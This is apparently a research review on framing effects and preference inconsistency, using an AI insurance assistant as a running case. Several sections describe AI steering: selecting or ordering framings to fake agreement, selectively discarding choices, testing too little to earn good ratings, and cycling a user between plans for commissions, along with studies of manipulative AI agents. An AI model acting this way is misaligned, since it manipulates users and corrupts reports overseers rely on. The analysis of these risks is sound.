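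Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in two data sets that developers can use to train AI models. In PRISM, people score a chatbot's answers, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

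Three of the PluriHarms prompt pairs were judged to mean the same thing in different words. Even on these, 16.7 percent of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. A rater could perhaps see some difference between the two requests. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so the 16.7 percent combines framing effects with any variation in how a person would rate the same prompt on different occasions.

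Ghafouri and colleagues sort such answers into four types. They illustrate the types with 44 cases from PRISM in which a person scored exactly the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

- Non-attitudes (25 cases): the person has no real opinion but answers because the task requires it. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
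- Constructed preferences (14 cases): the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same rater, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
- Measurement artifacts (4 cases): the person misreads or misunderstands the task. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and then 1.
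- Genuine preferences (1 case): the person has a real view that hasn't fully settled.

Any of the four can remove a ranking from P*. By Bernheim and Rangel's standards, though, only a measurement artifact is a good reason to discard an answer. Clearing up the misunderstanding and asking again can help in that case, but asking again about a non-attitude just produces another arbitrary answer.

Some misunderstandings never show up as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and so consistently answers a different question from the one intended. An insurance user who thinks the deductible is the most they could ever pay in a year may choose the lean plan under every framing. The assistant would find this only by checking what the user thinks "deductible" means.

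Contradictions of this kind can change the raters' collective verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Part of this gap may arise because a person who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Similarly, a user who always takes the cheapest plan without reading further would look perfectly stable, which could mislead an assistant.

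Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections. They report that raters who pass attention checks still contradict themselves, which is evidence against inattention as the cause. They argue that the contradictions don't average out over many raters, because the less consistent raters lean toward lower harm ratings. An assistant with one user can't average over people at all. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model of noise, because answers with no information in them need different treatment from answers that are informative under a given wording. To the complaint that repeated questions cost too much, they respond that repeating even a small subset would help. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other data sets, or whether filtering the raters produces better models.

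### Predicting the answers

An assistant that predicts its user's choices can try thousands of wordings without bothering the user. How useful this is depends on how well it predicts. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 people each made 13 choices between lotteries and later made 13 similar ones. An AI agent that saw a person's first 13 choices predicted 74 percent of the later ones, compared with 71 percent for an agent that saw only the person's written instructions and 65 percent for one that knew nothing about the person. A standard economic model given the same past choices reached 75 percent, so the agent was probably making good use of them. But the agent predicted 99 percent of the easy choices and only 69 percent of the hard ones, where wording is most likely to matter.

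People were harder to predict if their choices departed more from the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, many people take a sure prize over an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but take a 20 percent chance of the larger prize over a 25 percent chance of the smaller. Under the standard theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the choice. Each additional pattern of this kind lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points for the agent with past choices and by 4.1 points for the agent with written instructions. These patterns aren't framing effects, since the lotteries differ. But if the same people are also more sensitive to wording, which the experiment didn't test, then an assistant will predict worst for the users whose choices depend most on wording.

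The participants also had trouble telling which agent understood them better. Of those for whom one agent did better, 56 percent chose that agent to act for them, which is not reliably different from guessing.

Knowing much more about a person helps a model predict their answers less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins" by giving a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748, and the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a model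 can have a low average error on personality questionnaires simply by staying close to how people in general answer.

Predicting how an individual responds to a new wording is harder still. In Pilli and Nallur's *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), 1,648 people talked to a chatbot that then gave them a decision problem. The researchers gave language models each person's demographic details and earlier conversation and asked them to predict the choice. Three of the six problems tested framing effects. On these, GPT-4.1 was right 60 percent of the time for a version of the disease problem, 48 percent for a choice of restaurant and 63 percent for a choice between driving and public transport. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on a problem with two options. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the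 person's side of the conversation with random text, which suggests that the model made little use of what the person had said.

GPT-4.1 also greatly exaggerated the effect of the wording. Pilli and Nallur measure this effect with Cohen's h, which is 0 when wording makes no difference and about 3.1 when everyone chooses an option under one wording and nobody does under the other. In the disease problem, the effect on people was 0.2 after a simple conversation and 0.7 after a demanding one. GPT-4.1's predictions, with minimal instructions, implied effects of 1.8 and 2.4. Each person saw only one wording, so we can't tell from the data whether the model correctly predicted which individuals would have reversed their choice under the other.

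Other models make the opposite mistake. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on classic problems about biased judgment. The twins built with DeepSeek models showed no framing effect, although the people they modeled did as a group. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), a model that simulated participants chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, unless the prompt named the framing effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99 percent of the time under the gain wording and 38 percent of the time under the loss wording.

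An assistant could therefore reach almost any conclusion about its user, depending on the model and the prompt. An assistant that exaggerates framing effects would report ambiguity where the user has a settled preference. Missing them is worse, because the assistant would defer to preferences the user doesn't have and nothing would alert the user to the error. None of these tests used the strongest current models, which may do better. But GPT-5 reproduced the human pattern of biases less well than GPT-4.1 in Pilli and Nallur's tests, so a generally more capable model doesn't necessarily predict people better.

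The assistant can check some of its predictions by asking the user. Suppose it predicts that the user will pick the full plan over the middle plan under all of a thousand wordings, then asks about thirty of them at random. Even if every answer matches, almost 10 percent of the wordings could still reverse the choice. That limit would be the same without the predictions, so they strengthen the case for stability only if there is some separate reason to trust them.

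Predictions are more useful in the search for reversals. If the assistant predicts that a certain wording will lead the user to the middle plan, it can try that wording. If the user does choose the middle plan, and repeated answers rule out a slip, that is enough to show that the ranking fails. A wrong prediction uses up only one question. This assumes that asking the questions doesn't itself change what the user would choose.

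### The wording of the assistant's own instructions

An assistant's instructions can distort its predictions of what a user would choose. For example, a developer might ask it which plan the user would choose, or which plans the user would reject. If the prediction changes between the two, the framing effect is in the assistant, and the user may not share it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that models' estimates of how much a person values things depend on how someone asks for them. It recommends testing a model's consistency before relying on its estimates, and adds that a consistent model may still get the person's values wrong.

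Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested how wording affects the advice that models give. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, educational and legal decisions, and varied how each one stated the odds. A gain wording might mention a 60 percent chance of a good outcome, and the matching loss wording a 40 percent chance of not getting it. Seven models each recommended for or against the action or said they were uncertain. The recommendation changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4 percent of cases, but it reversed between for and against in only 0.63 percent. The most common change was from uncertain under the gain wording to against under the loss wording.

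Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues ran three of the models repeatedly on conversational versions of some scenarios. Two runs disagreed 7.1 percent of the time when the wording was identical and 34.3 percent of the time when one used gain wording and the other used loss wording, so random variation accounts for only a small part of the effect. An assistant that tests its user needs to make the same comparison, which is the reason for step 4.

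Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the odds in a standard form that always states both probabilities. This cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as when an identical prompt is repeated. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them only cut the rate to 22.8 percent. The researchers point out that consistent advice can still be bad advice. The standard form also doesn't settle what the user wants, because for the user it is one more framing.

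Giving a model more information is a less reliable remedy. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), six models chose between a safe option and a gamble. Without extra information, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains. For some models, paraphrasing the scenarios without changing gains into losses changed this gap by up to 50 points. When the models could read up to four cards with details about the options, the gap shrank for most of them but grew from 60 to 66 points for GPT-4o-mini. The details mostly counted against the gamble, which may partly explain why the gap shrank for most models.

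Chandramouli and Gernand tested no models that reason before answering, but they cite a comparison of 20 models in which gain and loss wording had little effect on how reasoning models chose between gambles. When Zhang and colleagues asked for advice instead, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason, changed their recommendations in about a third of cases.

Most framings can't be put in a standard form as easily as probabilities, where the chance that something happens fixes the chance that it doesn't. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas without changing the facts, and the new versions reversed models' decisions 28.6 percent of the time on average. In three small open models, versions that stressed different values reversed 36 to 47 percent of decisions, while plain paraphrases reversed 18 to 22 percent. More vivid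 descriptions reversed no more decisions than paraphrases did, so without the paraphrases the researchers might have mistaken ordinary instability for an effect of vividness. Simple prompting fixes from earlier work made the models more sensitive to framing. Adjusting the models' internal activations worked better, but an assistant can't do that to itself through its instructions.

An assistant can at least separate its own sensitivity to wording from the user's. It can vary its instructions for predicting the user's choice while keeping the description of the plans fixed, then do the reverse. Suppose its prediction changes in 30 percent of cases when the instructions vary and in 32 percent when the description varies. It then has almost no evidence that the description would affect the user, and should ask the user before calling the choice between the two plans ambiguous.

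## How questioning changes answers and can steer them

A test across many framings assumes that each answer shows what the user would choose under that framing alone. But when a user answers thirty questions in a row, the first twenty-nine can influence the last answer, much as exposure to an arbitrary number can. Bernheim and Rangel count such exposure as a framing, so the earlier questions are part of the framing too.

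That adds far more choice situations than an assistant can observe. Suppose it has five descriptions of the full plan and the lean plan, and uses each once. Any description could come first, or after some or all of the other four in any order. This gives 65 possible histories for each description and 325 for all five, and a single session covers only five of them. The other 320 matter if earlier questions affect later answers, and several experiments suggest that they do.

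### An arbitrary number and the answers that follow it

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could make either answer binding, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Depending on the product, students with numbers in the upper half offered 57 to 107 percent more than those in the lower half. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

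The answers were still orderly. More than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the other one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, and explain it by supposing that people start with only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If they are first asked whether they would pay $25 for the average wine, they could say yes or no. If they say yes, they must also value the rare wine at more than $25, and their later prices have to be consistent with that. Someone who remembers all their answers and sticks to them can pass every test of consistency even if they had no preference to begin with.

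The students might have been unsure how much they would enjoy the products, so Ariely and colleagues next used something people could sample in full. They played a 30-second high-pitched scream to 132 people, who then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60, and those who had seen no number asked for 44. All three groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds, so experience did not remove the effect of the first number.

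Question order also mattered in another experiment, in which 90 students priced longer versions of the sound, starting with either the shortest or the longest.

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

The students' opening prices were fairly close, although one group was pricing a sound six times as long. They then adjusted their prices up or down from there, so their final prices were far apart.

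The first number also outweighed later ones. Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each one, the students considered a hypothetical payment. Some saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and others saw the reverse order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. If the students had treated the numbers as information, the order would not have mattered.

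When students bid against each other in auctions, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with different numbers kept bidding different amounts. An assistant that asked all its users the same opening question might therefore find that they agree, and wrongly take the agreement as confirmation.

The first number did not change where the students ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus. Nor did it detectably change how many preferred the sound to having a finger squeezed in a vise. Comparisons between options may therefore be steadier than prices, but answers that don't involve money can shift too. In one experiment, 59 people chose between an unpleasant drink and the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of the sound would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, and those who had first considered three minutes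 would put up with 162 seconds. An insurance user would probably be most open to this influence when asked how much extra cover is worth. Choosing between two plans at different prices involves the same judgment, though less directly.

Later studies have found smaller effects. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a replication of the first scream experiment found an effect of 29 percent, about half the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. As Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects for common market goods. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, with larger effects when the number was not random. The numbers an assistant mentions, such as last year's premium, are rarely random, but they may also carry real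 information.

### The wish to give the same answer again

People may also match their earlier answers because they don't want to seem inconsistent. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, propose that people use consistency to show others, or themselves, that they know their own minds. They had 95 students read about a horrible murder. Of the 48 who then answered a single question, 92 percent agreed that the murderer should go to prison for life and never be released. The other 47 first said whether everyone, including dangerous criminals, deserves a second chance. Just over half agreed, and only 68 percent of all 47 then agreed to life in prison, 24 points fewer than in the first group. The extra question may have lowered agreement partly by bringing mercy to mind, which would be an ordinary framing effect.

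Hypothetical questions can also change real decisions. Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 students 15 euros each and let them donate any part of it to charity. Half the students had earlier been asked in a survey how much they would donate in such a situation, and had answered 4.27 euros on average. They then donated an average of 5.38 euros, while the other half donated 7.63. About two thirds of those who had been asked donated exactly the amount they had stated. The question lowered donations, although the researchers had expected people to exaggerate their generosity in the survey and then live up to it.

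An assistant's test consists mostly of hypothetical questions like this one. A user who casually picks the lean plan during the test might then buy it, even though they would have bought the full plan without the test. If the researchers guessed the direction of the effect wrongly, an assistant might too.

Early answers can also make people neglect new facts. Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 students to estimate the number of peas in a bowl, and paid them for accuracy. All of them learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, which was a useful hint because the bowl held 3,000. Of the students who had already given the experimenter an estimate, 28 percent ended up within 300 of the hint, compared with 54 percent of those who had not. Final estimates from the students who had answered early were about 500 peas further from the truth on average. This complicates the advice that an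 assistant should repeat its questions whenever it learns a new fact. A user who has already picked the lean plan ten times may give too little weight to the news that it excludes their hospital.

All the participants in these experiments were students, and the samples were small. Falk and Zimmermann think people most want to appear consistent when someone is watching. We can't tell from their experiments whether an AI assistant would have the same effect as a human observer.

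Sometimes a person has no existing preference for the questions to distort. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. Such people may form their preference by answering the question. That is not necessarily bad, since many people decide what they want by talking it through. But because the assistant chose the question that started the process, it would be misleading to present the result as something it had discovered.

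### How a test can produce the stability it reports

Suppose 20 percent of the framings in a pool would lead a user to choose the lean plan if the assistant asked with each one alone, and the rest would lead to the full plan. The user's first answer is the full plan. When a later framing favors the lean plan, the user sticks with the first answer nine times out of ten. The chance of a switch on any later question is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent, so the chance of twenty-nine more matching answers is 0.98²⁹, or about 56 percent. If earlier answers had no influence, the chance would be 0.8²⁹, or less than 0.2 percent.

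After thirty matching answers, the assistant would conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 9.5 percent of the framings reverse the choice. The true figure is 20 percent. The usual calculation is wrong here because it assumes the answers are independent, when the user is sticking to earlier answers. Repeating some questions word for word would make the result look even more reliable, because the user would stick to those answers too.

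The first question also affects which plan appears stable. If the user had picked the lean plan first and been just as reluctant to switch, the chance of a switch on each later question would be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. The chance of thirty matching answers for the lean plan would be about 9 percent. The same user could therefore pass the test by consistently choosing either plan.

### Predicting instead of asking

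An assistant can avoid these effects by predicting the user's answers instead of asking for them. For each description, it can estimate what the user would choose if they saw only that one, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule permits.

The user then has no good way to check the evidence. Someone who has answered thirty questions can object if the assistant misreports their answers. But if the assistant tells them they would pick the full plan under a thousand descriptions, they can only consider whether that sounds right, and hearing it may affect what they pick next. The assistant can check a prediction by asking, but only the first answer in a session is free of influence from earlier questions. Thirty such checks would take thirty sessions, and the user might still remember the earlier ones. This is a serious weakness because models often predict individual choices badly.

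The other difficulty is that the user never made the predicted choices. Bernheim and Rangel want to respect choices because they are choices, and a prediction is not a choice. A reasonable reply is that economists also estimate what people would do in unobserved situations. This is convincing when the predicted choice is a slight variation on one the user has made, such as the same two plans in a different order. It is less convincing when the whole ranking comes from predictions, because the assistant is then deferring to its own model of the user.

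### Steering within the rule

An assistant can follow every step of the rule and still push its user toward a particular plan. This can cause two kinds of error. In false agreement, the test ranks one plan above another even though a framing that should count would reverse the choice. In false ambiguity, the test leaves two plans unranked even though the user would choose the same one under every framing that should count.

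The simplest method is to choose which framings enter the test. Leaving framings out generally causes false agreement. The second insurance user, for example, picks the full plan when the description begins with illness and the lean plan when it begins with a quiet year. An assistant trying to sell the full plan can write twenty descriptions that all begin with illness, so the user picks the full plan every time and it ranks above the lean plan. Adding unsuitable framings generally causes false ambiguity. An assistant trying to sell the middle plan can add the form on which that plan is already ticked. If that form shouldn't count, adding it creates false ambiguity between the full plan and the middle plan.

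An assistant can steer a user through the order of its questions even if the list of framings is balanced. It can create false agreement by starting with the illness framing, getting the full plan as the first answer, and relying on the user's wish for consistency when it reaches the quiet-year framing. Earlier questions can also create false ambiguity. Suppose a user always picks the full plan over the middle plan if nobody has mentioned a number beforehand. In one session, the assistant first asks whether the user would pay $100 more a month for extra cover, and in another it asks about $10. If the low number makes extra cover seem less valuable, the user may pick the middle plan in that session, and the assistant can report a conflict.

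The rule lets the assistant label a choice as confused if there is evidence of a misunderstanding, so the assistant can dismiss unwelcome choices by looking for that evidence selectively. Suppose the user picks the lean plan under three descriptions, and answers any question about a plan's details wrongly one time in five. The assistant asks five such questions after each choice of the lean plan, and discards the choice if any answer is wrong. It has a 67 percent chance of discarding each choice, and about a 30 percent chance of discarding all three. Discarding all three while asking nothing after choices of the full plan creates false agreement. The assistant can also create false ambiguity by keeping a choice that the user made after misreading the deductible.

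Finally, the assistant chooses how to word the question that asks for a decision. Suppose it has tested the user fairly and correctly reported that the user ranks neither the full plan nor the lean plan above the other. If it then asks for a decision and mentions illness first, the user will take the full plan. The assistant has decided the outcome, even though its test was sound. If it later forgets how it asked and treats that decision as evidence of a settled preference, its record will overstate how consistently the user prefers the full plan.

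An assistant can combine these methods to sell the middle plan. It can use the ticked form during the test, to remove the ranking of the full plan above the middle plan, and again for the final question. It never overrules a choice, because it has steered the user to the middle plan.

An assistant can also steer a user's choice by how it groups the options. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models a user who doesn't yet know what each option is worth to them. The assistant divides the options into groups, the user learns the average value of each group and picks the best group, and this repeats until one option is left. Suppose the full plan is worth 9 to the user, the lean plan 7 and the middle plan 2. If the assistant asks, "The lean plan, or something else?", the user compares 7 with 5.5, the average of 9 and 2, and takes the lean plan. If it asks the same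 about the full plan, the user compares 9 with 4.5 and takes the full plan.

Banchio and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows the user's values can, with a single question, get the user to take any option worth at least the average of all the options. Here the average is 6, so the assistant can get the user to take the lean plan or the full plan but not the middle plan. At no point is everything still on offer worse than a group the user turned down, so nothing in the conversation gives them a reason to regret an answer. By Bernheim and Rangel's definition, this user chose between the lean plan and a group they knew little about, so the answer is not evidence that they would pick the lean plan over the full plan. An honest test would leave this answer out, but the assistant can still use such a question to steer the user's choice.

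### Why decisive assistants would test too little

An assistant might test a user's choices poorly even if it has no interest in selling a particular plan. If its developer trains it on users' ratings, and users prefer a clear recommendation to hearing that their choices don't settle the matter, training would favor a short test, because each additional framing could reveal a reversal. With a single framing, a consistent user's choices rank every pair of plans, so the assistant never has to report ambiguity.

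The developer could penalize the assistant for reporting rankings that turn out to be unstable, but someone would have to find the framing that reverses the choice. If the assistant avoids looking for that framing, its own records will rarely show that the ranking is unstable. The developer could instead reward stability directly, but Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* warns that models rewarded for keeping users' views the same may prevent users from changing their minds when they want to. In the insurance case, an assistant could earn such a reward by never mentioning the quiet year to someone who has chosen the full plan.

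### Evidence that AI systems steer people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people consider hypothetical purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. Some agents tried to help, some had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some had that aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

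In the financial scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 percent of cases after talking to either kind of manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, the figure was 28 percent according to the paper's results section and 36 percent according to its abstract, but the effect was large either way. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42 percent with the manipulative agents and 13 percent with the neutral one. A hidden aim was enough to shift people's choices, and psychological tactics added little.

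In the financial scenarios, 87 percent of participants found the agent with only a hidden aim helpful, and 79 percent said the same of the agent that also had tactics. Only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the first agent, and 29 percent in the second. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has tested them fairly.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The model could change what people believed and did, though the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*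 (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked a book using either a search engine or a chat agent. Unknown to them, a random fifth of the books were sponsored. The agents' persuasion had a large effect.

The agents in these experiments weren't limited to the methods open to an assistant that follows the rule. They could argue for an option and, in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, sometimes made up facts. But the experiments show that people often fail to notice when an AI system has an aim of its own, so letting the assistant design its own test is risky.

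### Safeguards on the framings

Researchers often guard against selective testing by fixing their methods before they collect data. This helps less with an assistant that can predict its user's answers, because it can have a good idea of the results before it writes its list of framings. Somebody who knows nothing about the user would have to choose the framings, for example by writing one standard set of descriptions for everyone who compares health plans. This would stop the assistant from tailoring the set to one person, but whoever writes the set could still bias it, and insurers might well prefer descriptions that dwell on illness. A standard set would also miss wordings that affect only a few users.

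A consumer organization could instead keep a large pool of descriptions and draw thirty at random for each user, so the assistant could not predict which ones would come up. The organization would still have to decide what belongs in the pool and in what proportions, and thirty draws can easily miss a rare reversal.

Randomizing recommendations does not protect users if the assistant sets the probabilities. Banchio and colleagues show that an assistant pursuing its own goal without knowing the user's values does best by randomizing its recommendations, with probabilities that suit that goal. With n options, this guarantees it at least 1/(n − 1) of what it could get if it knew the user's values, whereas no fixed sequence guarantees it any positive share. Writing for Bocconi University, Banchio argues that regulating what AI systems say is not enough, and that who designs the conversation,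 and with what objectives, may matter more. Akbulut and colleagues' results support the first claim, since a reviewer who counted manipulative phrases could misjudge how much an assistant had influenced its users.

If an outside party randomizes the order of the questions, with each order equally likely, order effects should roughly balance across many users, but each user's answers could still depend on which question came first. Spreading the questions over several weeks would probably weaken the influence of earlier answers. But the user's health or income might change in the meantime, and then the assistant couldn't tell whether a new answer came from the framing or from the changed facts.

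Selective labelling is easier to prevent, because the assistant can ask the same comprehension questions whichever plan the user picks. Someone still has to decide how hard those questions should be, because a test that almost everyone fails would let the assistant discard nearly any choice.

A second assistant, from a different developer, could be rewarded for finding framings that reverse the rankings the first one reports. This would counter the incentive to test too little, but it would also encourage the second assistant to search for strange or confusing descriptions. Both assistants would therefore need to agree to a rule, written by someone else, about which framings count. To search well, the second assistant would need to predict the user's reactions, so the user would have to give it the same years of messages.

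## What to do when framings disagree

Even a fair test will usually leave some options unranked. The second insurance user's choices show only that they prefer the full plan to the middle plan, so the assistant can drop the middle plan but can't rank the other two. If enrollment closes on Friday, it has to describe both by then, and the user will probably take whichever one the description favors.

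### The influence that remains

Following the rule reduces the assistant's influence, because the assistant can't recommend the middle plan while the full plan is on sale, however attractive it could make the middle plan sound. But the way the assistant opens still determines whether the user chooses the full plan or the lean plan. If the full plan costs $300 a month more, the order of two paragraphs determines how the user spends $3,600 a year, and the assistant complies with the rule either way.

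*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* models an extreme version of this situation, in which all the options are equally good and each gets a boost when someone highlights it. Without highlighting, people choose every option equally often, and highlighting some of them breaks the tie in their favor. Describing every plan with the same enthusiasm would cancel the effect in a different version of the model, where each option's boost is proportional to how good it already is, because highlighting everything then leaves the relative chances unchanged. It doesn't work if the options are equally good and some gain more from attention than others. A hospital bill makes a better story than a low premium, so a warm paragraph about each plan could still favor the full plan.

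*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a model's wording can lead people away from the choice that standard theory recommends. The wording can distort how they update their beliefs, or it can change how they value the outcomes. An assistant can use comprehension questions to catch distorted beliefs, but it has no similar check on how the user values outcomes, because there is no correct answer to compare with.

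### How harmless changes can add up to a loss

Suppose the user starts with the full plan. In the first year, the assistant describes a quiet year first and suggests the lean plan, and the user agrees. The user's choices don't rank the full plan above the lean plan, so the rule gives no reason to object. In the second year, the assistant shows the lean and middle plans in a table that lists plans from most cover to least, and the user takes the middle plan. The user's choices don't rank these two plans either, so the rule again gives no reason to object. The user has now exchanged the full plan for the middle plan, which they would never choose with the full plan available.

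In the third year, the assistant can point out that the full plan is better. The user agrees, as they would under every description, and is back on the plan they started with. An assistant that earns a small commission on each change can keep making money by repeating the sequence.

The theorem that P* has no circles doesn't prevent this, because it covers only circles in which P* or R′ supports every step. Neither supports the move from the full plan to the lean plan, since under the illness framing the user will take only the full plan. The only justification for the move is that the user's choices don't rank the full plan higher. A planner can lead someone in a circle by making any move that the choices don't rule out, but not by making only moves that they support.

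The middle plan isn't necessary. The assistant could describe a quiet year and sell the user the lean plan, then describe a serious illness and sell back the full plan for $5 a month more than before. The user will accept both changes as long as their preference under each description is worth more than $5 a month to them. They end up with their original plan and pay $60 a year more for it.

An assistant with a memory could avoid the loss by keeping a list of the plans the user has given up and never proposing a plan that ranks below any of them. After the change to the lean plan, it would propose neither the middle plan nor the costlier version of the full plan. The user could still switch between the full plan and the lean plan, and would lose nothing except any fees.

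The memory can also make the assistant treat two users differently when they face the same future. If both react identically to every description and both now have the lean plan, but only one used to have the full plan, the assistant would be willing to offer the middle plan only to the user who never had the full plan. If the other user can't get the full plan back, refusing to offer them the middle plan doesn't undo the loss. And if the insurer has since ended the full plan for everybody, that user would have lost it anyway, so the assistant should take it off the list. It would be better for the assistant to check, before suggesting the lean plan, whether the user would be able to return to the full plan, and to warn them if not.

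A stricter policy, which needs no memory, is to change the user's plan only if the new plan ranks above the current one. Someone with the middle plan would move to the full plan, and someone with either of the other plans would keep it. Because P* has no cycles, a series of such changes can never leave the user with a plan that ranks below their original one.

### An AI that can change what people want

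Carroll and colleagues consider nearly the same policy for AI systems that can have a lasting effect on what a person wants. In their model, a person's cognitive state θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward a person in state θ would assign when the AI takes action a and the world goes from s to s′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward under π, with every event scored by R_θ, even after the person's state has changed.

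In the main example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or expose him to conspiracy theories in each round. In his natural state, Bob rates each exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the results over three rounds are as follows.

| What the AI does in all three rounds | Judged by Bob's natural state | Judged by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | Judged by Bob as he is in each round |
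|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposes him | −300 | +300 | +100 |

In the last column, Bob objects once and then approves twice. An AI that maximizes this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though beforehand he doesn't want to become one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems have this objective when they learn from what users click on over time.

Using Bob's judgment from a different time doesn't solve the problem. If the AI goes by his judgment at the end, one exposure is enough to win his approval. If it goes by his judgment at the beginning, he is safe only if the AI meets him in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, the AI will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest.

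Carroll and colleagues therefore call a policy π unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach, where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. This allows influence, but only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every one of those states. Doing nothing always qualifies, so they also require the chosen policy to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is at least as good according to every state and better according to at least one.

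A policy that exposes Bob n times on average scores −100n by the standards of his natural state, so only doing nothing achieves the required score of at least 0. Carroll and colleagues expect the same result in many other settings. They compare eight possible objectives for an AI that can change people's preferences, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

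Caution seems right for Bob because of the story about conspiracy theories, not because of the ratings. The same ratings could describe a child who dislikes reading and a tutor who could teach the child to love it, and then doing nothing looks like the mistake. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own alternative stories, and conclude that the formal model alone sometimes doesn't determine the right objective.

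For the insurance user, the result of this policy depends on which plan they have now, if any. If they have the middle plan, moving them to the full plan qualifies because it is better under all three framings. If they have the full plan or the lean plan, every change is worse under some framing, so the assistant should not change their plan. If they have no insurance and would prefer any plan to none under every framing, all three plans qualify. The Pareto condition then removes only the middle plan, so the original conflict between the full and lean plans remains. An objective that favors inaction therefore helps only when inaction is a reasonable choice.

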